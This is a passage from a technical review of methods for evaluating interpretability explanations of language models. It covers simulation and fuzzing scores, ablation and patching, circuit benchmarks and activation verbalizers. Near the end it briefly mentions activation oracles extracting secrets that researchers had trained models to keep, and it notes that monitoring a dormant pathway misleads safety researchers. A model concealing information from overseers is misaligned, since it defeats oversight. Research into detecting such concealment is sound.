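The first term is the credit for predicting which tokens within an excerpt have higher activations, and r_w is the correlation between the tokens' real and predicted differences from their excerpt's average. The second term is the credit for predicting which excerpts have higher averages, and r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted averages. The score η is what a judge would get by predicting each excerpt's true average on all its tokens, and η̂ is the corresponding quantity for the judge's predictions. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's full score was 0.160. A judge couldn't actually make those predictions without the true activations, and a good description should earn some credit for identifying the right excerpts. But the total score alone doesn't show whether a judge can predict differences between tokens within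 an excerpt.

Chen proposes a criterion with two parts. Let S be the best score that any explanation-free rule, from a set chosen in advance, gets on the same items. A score counts as evidence about a description only if:

1. the judge scores above S with the real description, and
2. the judge scores no higher than S with a shuffled description, meaning one that doesn't belong to the feature.

To show that a judge could meet this standard, Chen cut new windows at random positions, which lowered the score of the best fixed-position rule to 0.015. On these windows, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers, had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

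A judge that fails the first part may still be using the description. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that inactive windows had the same pattern of marks as active ones, which reduced the counting rule's score to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B had scored 0.861 on the original items, and its score changed by only 0.001, so it apparently had not relied on the number of marks. Gemma 3 27B's score rose by 0.028, although the code could not parse a quarter of its answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active windows 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, so it may have used a different cue.

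### Descriptions that are half right

A shuffled description is usually completely wrong, but a useful score should also drop when a description is merely too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether metrics do this, using units whose labels showed which inputs contained the right concept. In one test, they deleted half the labels at random, which imitates describing a "pets" neuron as "dogs". In the other, they added as many wrong labels as there were right ones, which imitates describing it as "animals". A metric passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of units in both tests.

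Only five of the 18 metrics clearly passed. Balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing, did well with missing labels but registered the extra ones for only 54% of real units. The reason is that most units are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a broad description fits those 10 and 10 others. Its balanced accuracy is

½ × (10/10 + 9,980/9,990) = 0.9995

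which is almost perfect, although the description is wrong about half the texts it fits. One of the metrics that passed, F1, combines the share of active texts that fit the description (here 1) with the share of fitting texts that are active (here 0.5):

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Correlation, the basis of simulation scoring, also passed when the inputs were a random sample. It failed when half of the inputs were drawn from those that activated the unit most strongly, as in OpenAI's method. This supports EleutherAI's complaint that simulation scoring scores broad descriptions too highly. Oikarinen and colleagues then measured how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units with known functions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0, correlation scored an average of 0.88 with random inputs and 0.66 with the mixed sample.

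Random sampling is inefficient for rare features, since thousands of texts may contain only one active example. Having a language model write texts that fit the description avoids this problem but favors descriptions that are too narrow. For example, if a neuron that activates on pets is described as "dogs", the texts written for that description would all activate it, and the test would miss that it also activates on cats.

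### Changing settings that should not matter

Scores can also change when the feature stays the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), the researchers scored features from two models while changing one setting at a time: the random draw of activating examples, the collection of text, the explainer, or the wording of the description. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

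ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the setting changes. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
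| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depended on the wording, but a feature's score on one random draw barely predicted its score on another. Fuzzing was poor in every row, though it was the least bad on the random draw. Some of the variation between text collections is legitimate, because a feature may be easier to describe on Wikipedia than on computer code. But scores also disagreed between the two general collections, where that explanation is less convincing.

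Together, the four settings accounted for more of the variance than the sparse autoencoder's design did, on every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%.

However, the samples were small. Each collection had 320,000 tokens (10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens), whereas Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. Requiring ten activating examples would have excluded about half of the Apertus features, so much of the noise may come from rare features with few examples. The ICC also falls when features really do have similar scores. On the other hand, the study would miss a cue that is present under every setting because, as Chen points out, such a cue adds no variance.

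### Whether rankings survive

Researchers mostly use these scores to compare features, explainers or dictionaries, and a comparison can be right even if both scores are too high. Some evidence supports this. Chen scored 49 features with Jev on Neuronpedia's windows and again on the new windows, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The planned test did not show that the position cue had reordered the features, but it did not rule this out either. When Chen planted a position cue in half the features, the test did not detect it in any of 200 trials. However, the planted cue barely changed the ranking, so it is unknown whether the test could detect a real reordering. More direct evidence comes from fuzzing, where Llama's rankings with the original and the rebuilt marks had a correlation of 0.95.

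The random draws are a bigger problem for anyone choosing individual features. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features on one draw with the ten highest on another. For simulation, detection and purity, the lists overlapped about as much as they would by chance, or less. A researcher who picks the ten best-described features for closer study could therefore get a different ten from another draw.

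Averages are steadier than individual scores because much of the noise cancels out. Across the four text collections, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but its mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, a large difference compared with the gaps that dictionary designers report. Comparisons within one pipeline are therefore much safer than comparisons between papers, although the choice of test can still affect them. The largest difference between two designs on Pythia was a small-to-medium effect on simulation, and it almost disappeared on fuzzing.

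A gap of 0.03 between two dictionaries' scores is weak evidence that one has learned much more than the other. Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score 0.03 higher for a large Gemma 2 9B dictionary than for a smaller one. When Chen rescored features from both with a Llama judge, the smaller dictionary came out slightly ahead with or without the mark cues, by a margin that could be chance. Removing the cues changed the gap by only 0.004, so they did not create the ordering for that judge. On a related test, Korznikov and colleagues found that trained dictionaries also scored 0.03 higher than restricted versions of them.

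### Treating explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues argue that these failures call for ordinary statistical practice. They treat an explanation as an estimate, which needs a stated question, a margin of error and a comparison with an alternative hypothesis. An explanation e has an expected error of

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer from e)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. For a unit description, q could be "how strongly does the unit activate on this text?", and the answer from e would be the judge's prediction. Researchers have to say which texts they mean. If even the best available description has a large error, short descriptions are the wrong kind of explanation for that unit.

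Activation-prediction scores should usually be compared with scores from a randomized network, because beating chance can be too easy. In the simplest example, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove such weak correlations, but Heap and colleagues found scores for random networks that were too far above chance for the correction to remove.

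A researcher can instead run the same analysis on several randomized networks and count how many score as well as the real one. If the real network scores higher than all B randomized ones, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 randomized networks are enough to get below 0.05. Some randomizations, such as shuffling labels or resetting one block of the model, take little compute. Sparse autoencoders take more because each randomized network needs a new dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each dictionary, so 20 would take about ten days.

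Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes for these problems so far, including random baselines, are already statistical remedies, and that researchers would apply them more consistently if they recognized them as such. This is their answer to the objection that better methods will fix the problems one by one.

More data will not always distinguish between two explanations, because both can make the same predictions throughout a test, as the two descriptions of the "stop" neuron did on "Please don't stop me now". When this happens, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report both explanations or use a test on which their predictions differ. When several internal pathways could each produce the same behavior, the more informative test is usually to change one of them and see what happens.

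## Testing explanations by intervening on the model

A description can predict a neuron's activations perfectly even if the neuron has no effect on what the model writes because no later layer uses its output. To detect this, researchers intervene by changing part of the model or its input and checking whether the output changes.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a milder version of this problem in GPT-2 small. The model read sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the name that has appeared only once. A sparse autoencoder had features that were far more active when one particular name was the answer. Switching off one of them lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.7 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). The right name's average lead was 3.73 logits. With fifteen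 of these features switched off together, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. The most selective features tended to have less effect than the moderately selective ones. The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activation, so the model probably used much information that these features didn't capture.

### Four kinds of intervention

Suppose a model continues "The year after 2023 is" with "2024", and someone has described one of its neurons as "years".

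*Ablation* removes the neuron's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. If the model's answer depends on the neuron, ablation should make the answer worse.

*Activation patching* replaces the neuron's activation with the one it had on another prompt, such as "The year after 2000 is". An *interchange intervention* is a patch for which the explanation predicts the new output. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer "2001", even though the prompt still contains 2023. For a base prompt b, a source prompt s and an activation a, the prediction is

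output on b, with a set to its value on s = output on s

The share of prompt pairs for which this holds is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

*Steering* means adding to the activation, or holding it at a high value, while the model writes freely. With the "years" neuron turned up, the model should mention more years when it continues a prompt like "I think".

These interventions test different things. An ablation tests whether the model needs the part, but the answer can stay the same even if the model normally uses the part, because other parts sometimes compensate for its loss. An interchange intervention tests whether changing the part is enough to change the answer in the predicted way. Steering can show what the part is able to make the model write, but the part may not normally have that effect, because steering can push it to values it never reaches on ordinary text.

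### Deleting words from the input

Token attributions concern the input, so the simplest intervention is to delete the highlighted words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures based on this:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the input, r is the highlighted words, and m is the probability the model gives to its original answer. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing those words lowers the probability substantially, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words leaves it nearly the same.

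Suppose a model is 90% sure that "a dull film with a good cast" is a negative review, and an attribution method highlights "dull". Without that word the probability falls to 30%, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. With only that word it is 85%, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both scores are good. If the review were instead "a dull, tedious film", deleting "dull" might barely change the probability, since "tedious" is enough for the same answer. Comprehensiveness would then be near zero, although "dull" alone still supports the answer.

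Many methods give every token a score instead of highlighting a few, so DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.19 for the method LIME, 0.13 for attention weights (which measure how much the model draws on each token) and 0.06 for random scores. Attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked as evidence, so they were more plausible but, measured by comprehensiveness, less faithful. LIME has an advantage on this test because it gets its scores by altering the input many times and recording how the prediction changes, which is close to what the test does.

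The main objection to deletion tests is that they produce text unlike anything the model was trained on. A model may lose confidence because the input is strange, even if it didn't rely on the deleted words. Confidence can also rise for no obvious reason. On long medical articles, one of the models in ERASER became more confident when it received only the highlighted tokens, and slightly more confident when it received only random tokens.

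There are several replies, but none is complete. DeYoung and colleagues include random deletions for comparison, since those also produce strange text and a good attribution should do better. This works only if both kinds of deletion are about equally strange. ROAR, a method that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, retrains the model on inputs with the words removed, so that such inputs are no longer unusual. But the retrained model may rely on words that the original ignored, so the results may not explain the original. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, reject whole-word deletion as inaccurate and use "soft" versions of both measures, which randomly hide part of the information about each token according to its importance. This is a smaller change, but the model didn't see partly hidden words in training either.

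Interventions inside the model can reduce the problem by taking the replacement value from a second ordinary prompt, as in the example with 2000 and 2023. Each part then has a value that some input produces, though the model may still never have produced those values together.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested neuron descriptions written by GPT-4, using observation and intervention. For the observations, they sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit each description, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated on those words. They also searched ordinary text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the description.

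The neurons activated on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the words that activated them fit. One neuron, described as responding to four-digit years, activated on 1959 but not on 2003. Among these 300 descriptions, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test, so a higher score did not mean a more accurate description.

The interventions covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for about 80,000 of the descriptions. For each concept, the researchers chose tasks that depend on it, such as converting miles to kilometers or naming a country's capital. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4 had linked them to the concept, swapped the activations of the top-ranked ones between two prompts, and measured interchange intervention accuracy.

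Neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept's words did far better than both. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. So in these tasks, a neuron's activation pattern was a good guide to whether the neuron mattered, but GPT-4's descriptions had failed to capture that pattern. Even the successful swaps involved hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. A correct explanation of one neuron may still fail such a test if the model spreads the concept over many neurons.

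### Descriptions based on the output

If a description is supposed to cover a unit's effect on the output, the explainer should probably see some evidence of that effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of providing it. The cheaper one takes the unit's direction v and applies the step that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores:

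w = W × LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm rescales the direction, W is the model's output matrix, and each entry of w is the score for one token. The explainer uses the tokens with the highest and lowest scores to describe the unit. The second method amplifies the unit on random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

One feature activated mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Neither observation fully describes the feature, but together they suggest that it adds the idea of war to business and social subjects, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

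To score descriptions on output, the researchers had the model continue three open-ended prompts with the feature turned up to each of four strengths, which gave 12 short texts. They did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model then read the description and picked the set of texts it matched, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For features of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the running activation that each layer adds to), the judge was right 49% of the time with ordinary descriptions written from activating texts, 57% with descriptions from the output matrix, and 55% with those from changed tokens. With descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence, it was right about 66% of the time.

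Ordinary descriptions usually did better at predicting what activates a feature, and combined descriptions generally did best on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy. It is also fairly easy, because even a vague description can rule out two unrelated features.

Output evidence can also help with features that never activate on the available text. The researchers wrote prompts for 1,850 such features, based on the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the layers that contain neurons. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and one token, so they show that a feature isn't dead but reveal little about what it is for.

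Paulo and colleagues also scored descriptions by intervention. They cut each prompt at the first token where the feature activates, then either turned the feature up from there or held it at zero while the model continued the text. Turning any feature up far enough can make the model produce nonsense, so they adjusted the strength each time until the model's next-token probabilities had shifted by a set amount. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the resulting scores correlated negatively with several scores based on activating texts. A researcher who keeps only the features that score well on detection or fuzzing may therefore discard the ones whose effects are easiest to describe.

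### Steering compared with simpler methods

People often choose a feature for steering by its description, so steering with it is another test of the feature and its label. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering with sparse-autoencoder features to simple alternatives, such as asking for the concept in the prompt, and found that the alternatives worked better.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this result was partly unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used examples of the desired concept to select and label the features, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a reference method in the benchmark that trains the model further with relatively little compute. This suggests that some of the failures came from choosing the wrong feature for a concept, not from a lack of good features. But selecting features this way requires labeled examples for every concept, and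 sparse autoencoders appeal to researchers partly because they don't need such labels. Anyone who has the labeled examples can also use them to train the model directly.

### Circuits

A circuit is a claim about many parts at once: these components and connections produce the behavior, and the rest of the model is not needed for it. Researchers test the claim by ablating everything outside the circuit. For the sentence about Mary and John, let m be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The circuit's *faithfulness* is

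f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If these give leads of 4.0, 3.3 and 0.5, faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

The full model always has a faithfulness score of 1, so faithfulness alone would favor very large circuits. *Minimality* means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts, and *completeness* means that it has all the parts the model uses for the behavior. One way to check completeness is to remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model, which should reduce the performance of both equally. If the full model's performance drops less, it probably has a backup that the circuit leaves out.

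The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025), scores methods for finding circuits by combining faithfulness and size. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One of the two main measures is the average distance from perfect faithfulness across sizes:

distance = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

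Here k is the share of connections in the circuit. Random circuits score about 0.7 and a perfect method would score 0. The other measure, the area under f, is higher for methods that find the parts that help with the task.

The best method overall, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. On the name task with the model Qwen-2.5, one version scored 0.02, compared with 0.49 for patching every connection (lower is better). Exact patching can do worse because it measures connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of patching many together. It was also so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Harder tasks left more room for improvement. On difficult science questions, the best score for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18.

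The benchmark's second part tests explanations that describe an algorithm the model uses. Suppose the explanation is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a 1. For 17+25 the carry is 1, and for 30+47 it is 0. If some part of the activation stores the carry, copying that part from the second problem into the first should change the first answer from 42 to 32.

No method could reliably isolate the carry. Results were at chance for Gemma 2 2B, and the best result for Llama was 65%. These models may add without carrying, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it computes 36+59, or they may store the carry in a form that the methods can't isolate.

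Swaps worked better on multiple-choice questions, where the explanation is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions to pass the swap test, swapped the position successfully in 84% of cases at Llama's best layer on easy science questions. Swapping a selection of the activation's individual numbers worked in 82% of cases, and swapping a selection of sparse-autoencoder features worked in only 67%. Across the tasks, those features were generally no better than the raw numbers, which is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' finding that partly random dictionaries score well on causal editing.

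Swapping the entire activation at the best layer moved the final answer letter 100% of the time. High scores like this can be misleading, because copying the whole activation will usually copy the answer without showing where or how the model stores it.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark improved on these results by combining several circuit-finding methods and, in the second part, by training more flexible, nonlinear ways of dividing up the activation. More flexibility also makes it easier to find an explanation that passes the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Sutter and colleagues in which methods of this kind produced explanations even for random networks. These methods therefore need to be compared against a randomized network, just as activation-prediction scores do.

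### What to put in place of an ablated part

Ablation removes an activation, so researchers must choose what to replace it with. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined seven studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The replacement can be zero, random noise, an average, or a value from another prompt. Researchers also differ on whether to replace a whole component or a single connection, and whether to do so at every token.

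The best-known circuit for the name task has a published faithfulness of 87%. When Miller and colleagues retested it by ablating connections instead of components, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacement values taken from other prompts gave lower scores than averages did. The scores depended even on whether the researchers averaged over prompts before or after dividing. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and on some prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the full model's lead.

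Some of these choices change what the experiment tests. Setting a part's output to zero removes all the information it carries, including that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with its average over similar sentences keeps that information, because it is the same in all of them, and removes only the information about which name to write. Researchers need the first kind of ablation to study how the model decides to write a name, and the second to study how it picks between Mary and John.

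Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny models compiled from known programs. In one model, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which don't vary between inputs. The connection belonged in the circuit under zero ablation, but not when the researchers replaced its value with one from another input. Three circuit-finding methods had seemed to fail on these models, but they recovered the correct circuits perfectly once the researchers defined those circuits using the same kind of ablation as in the search. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation produced it, but the disagreement between scores doesn't mean that circuits are arbitrary.

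### Several explanations can pass the same test

A harder problem remains even when everyone agrees on the procedure. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network might compute this as "A or B, but not both", or check separately for "A without B" and "B without A". The network was small enough that the researchers could list its circuits and test the possible explanations.

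They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behavior perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be implemented. Both algorithms fit, with 159 placements that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The second result is more serious for intervention tests because these placements passed one, while the 85 circuits only had to give the right outputs when run on their own.

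The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training the network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers, up to about four functions.

Wrong explanations may be easier to rule out in large language models than in these networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, whereas a language model has to handle an enormous variety of text. The result with several functions also supports this. But the effect of network size suggests the opposite, and Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognizes handwritten digits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear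 in larger models should explain why it would.

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. In a dispute about DAS, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction in the activation can change the model's answer by switching on a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use for the task. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanation still lets people predict and control the model. Both can be right, depending on what the explanation is for. An engineer who only wants to change the answer can use the dormant pathway, but a safety researcher who monitors it to learn what the model is doing will miss the pathway the model normally uses.

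People who want a single explanation can make the tests stricter. Several circuits may be equally small, and one extra component is a weak reason to reject an explanation, so choosing the smallest circuit is not enough. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria at once. When the data fit several explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends restricting which kinds of explanation researchers allow. When the model actually has several pathways that each produce the behavior, researchers can disable one before testing another.

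An intervention that works on one set of prompts may not work on another. When Munigety changed the names, wording and subject matter of the prompts, the name features had much weaker effects on the output, even where they still activated in the same way. A prediction test would not detect this weaker effect.

A successful swap also doesn't show that the description is worded correctly. If the model answers "2001" after the swap from 2000 to 2023, the neuron could represent a year, any four-digit number, or the number that the model is about to add one to. Another swap could help distinguish these possibilities. If the neuron represents only years, its activation on "The page after page 2000 is" should not make the model answer "2001" to the question about 2023. This test requires a description precise enough to predict the result, but more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons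 contain the vague phrase "related to".

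## Whether a description of an activation tells more than the input does

The unit descriptions in the previous sections each cover many texts, whereas a *verbalizer* works on one text at a time. It is a language model that takes the target's activation on that text and describes the activation in words or answers questions about it. Its output may contain nothing that a person couldn't learn from the text itself, even though it can read like a report of what the target was thinking.

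### How verbalizers work

A researcher runs the target on a text and saves its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens. The researcher then gives the verbalizer a prompt with a placeholder for each saved activation, such as "? ? Is this a positive sentiment?". At each placeholder, the researcher replaces the verbalizer's own activation with the saved one, or adds the saved one to it. The verbalizer then answers as usual. It is normally a copy of the target, because different models represent information differently.

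Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, use a copy of the model as the verbalizer, without further training. Both insert the activation of a single token into the copy and assume that a model can interpret its own activations in a new place. Researchers usually try Patchscopes at every layer of the verbalizer and count the result as correct if any attempt contains the right answer.

Other verbalizers learn from questions with known answers. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which is both the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and a dataset for that task. In the dataset's conversations, the target model gets an instruction such as "Talk like a pirate", so the researchers know the right answer to a question about its tone. Their training method, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), inserts the activations of all the tokens at one layer.

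*Activation oracles* are verbalizers with broader training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, combined the LatentQA questions with yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the saved activations. This came to about a million examples. They insert each activation v by adding it to the oracle's own activation h:

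h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula gives the inserted activation the same length as h, so activations from different layers need no separate adjustment.

### Two ways to get the right answer

Suppose the target model's input is "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer's output is that this person comes from Pakistan. The target may have associated the name with Pakistan, so that its activation contained the country and the verbalizer decoded it. Or the activation may have contained only the name, and the verbalizer inferred the country from associations it learned in its own training. In the second case, the output shows that the target received the name but reveals nothing about how the target processed it.

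Researchers want a verbalizer to report *privileged information*, meaning facts about a model that its internals reveal but its input and output text do not. Training doesn't necessarily favor this, because a verbalizer can answer most of the training questions by recovering the target model's text, a method researchers call *text inversion*.

### A baseline that sees only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalizers need the activations. They used six tasks from earlier papers on Patchscopes and LIT, such as naming a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. In the baseline, an ordinary copy of the model received the original text and the question, with no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

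| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

LIT beat the baseline on Llama's two sports tasks, scoring 0.84 to 0.76 on naming an athlete's sport, for example, but it scored only 0.45 to the baseline's 0.58 on naming the country a food comes from. The 20-token limit favored LIT, which had learned to answer briefly, over a chat model that may take longer to reach the answer. Patchscopes' results were unstable. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama test with the jobs in a different order, its average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still well below the baseline.

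Both copies of Llama store the fact that the United States uses the dollar, so the answer is the same whichever copy supplied it. The tie between LIT and the baseline therefore doesn't show that LIT ignores the information stored in the target, and these tasks can't show that a verbalizer conveys privileged information. Earlier papers had used the tasks to evaluate these methods.

### Rebuilding the input

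Text inversion can explain the scores only if the activations contain enough of the text. Li and colleagues checked this by training separate models to reconstruct a text from Llama's activations at layer 15. The reconstructions were almost word for word when the models had the activations of all the tokens. With only one activation, they kept the structure but lost the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

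An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. With text rebuilt from all the activations, it averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, although it did worse than LIT on the sports tasks. With text rebuilt from one activation by the better of the two reconstruction models, it averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. It scored higher than Patchscopes on currencies and products but much lower on sports and constellations. However, Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each answer, one for each layer of the verbalizer. With a single attempt from the same layer as the reconstruction, Patchscopes averaged below 0.10.

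This means text inversion could explain the scores, but doesn't establish that LIT or Patchscopes works that way. Finding out where the answers come from requires a target and a verbalizer with different knowledge.

### When the two models know different facts

Li and colleagues created such differences with PersonaQA, a set of 72 made-up people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained the target on hundreds of biographies and interviews about each person, gave it the text "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the verbalizer about that person.

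In the first version, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second version shuffles the facts, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, the names and facts are both invented, such as a player of "Zephyrball" from "Veloria". The researchers later enlarged this third version to 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per question, and also trained verbalizers on part of it. The table gives accuracy on Llama, averaged over the six kinds of fact.

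| Target has learned | Verbalizer has learned | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | Nothing extra | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled facts | Nothing extra | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Invented facts | Nothing extra | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Invented facts | Invented facts | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Nothing extra | Invented facts | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against these verbalizers. The target had never encountered the invented world, so a verbalizer that only translated its activations would score 0. Both methods did about as well as they did with a target that had learned the facts. Some of this was probably guessing, since there were ten or fewer possible answers, but even then the verbalizer was giving specific answers that the target had never learned.

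The results with shuffled facts support the same conclusion. For 94% of the people, LIT named the country that fit the name, and for 3% it named the country that the target had learned. This result is a little less clear because LIT might have been reading associations with the names that the target, also a Llama model, had before it learned the shuffled facts. Patchscopes's score of 0.12 may not reflect access to the new facts, because the researchers got a similar pattern, averaging 0.08, by asking a text-only model 32 times and accepting any correct answer.

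The wording of the question also influenced LIT's answers. When the activations came from a text about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin but the question suggested that the currency must be the shekel, its answer was that it was "indeed the Shekel".

One objection is that the activations may not have contained the learned facts. When prompted, the target could recall between 50% and 92% of the invented facts, depending on the kind of fact, but it may not retrieve a person's favorite drink every time it reads their name. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly, and it averaged only about 0.25, roughly the same as LIT. So the zeros in the third row may be partly due to facts missing from the activations. This objection doesn't explain the last row, where the right answer was "unknown".

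### Information that is not in the text

Li and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter models and only LatentQA training, and broader training seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of PersonaQA, with 100 people and shuffled facts, and trained target models on it. Their activation oracles had not been trained on activations from these targets. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for a fully trained oracle, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The input contained only the person's name, so the oracles apparently read some of the learned facts from the activations. They still missed most of the facts and gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt. Oracles also did well at extracting secrets that researchers had trained models to keep.

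Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce text inversion by changing the training questions. They had a language model split the target model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing LatentQA with these questions gave the largest single improvement on their benchmark, raising the score from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. All their changes together raised it to 0.44.

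One test uses the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answer changes. An oracle that reads only those tokens would fail. But the earlier context is also part of the input, so an oracle could pass by recovering more of the text.

Bauer and colleagues made a more informative comparison by testing the original oracle against a model that read the full text. They asked the oracle why the target model, Qwen3-8B, was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it had only the last token's activation and 2.10 when it had the last 50 activations. The second score was better than Qwen3-8B's own when it read the whole text. Li and colleagues' Patchscopes results, which rely on one activation, may therefore understate what a verbalizer can do with more. Still, 2.10 is a low score, and Bauer and colleagues warn that the language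 models grading such answers are unreliable.

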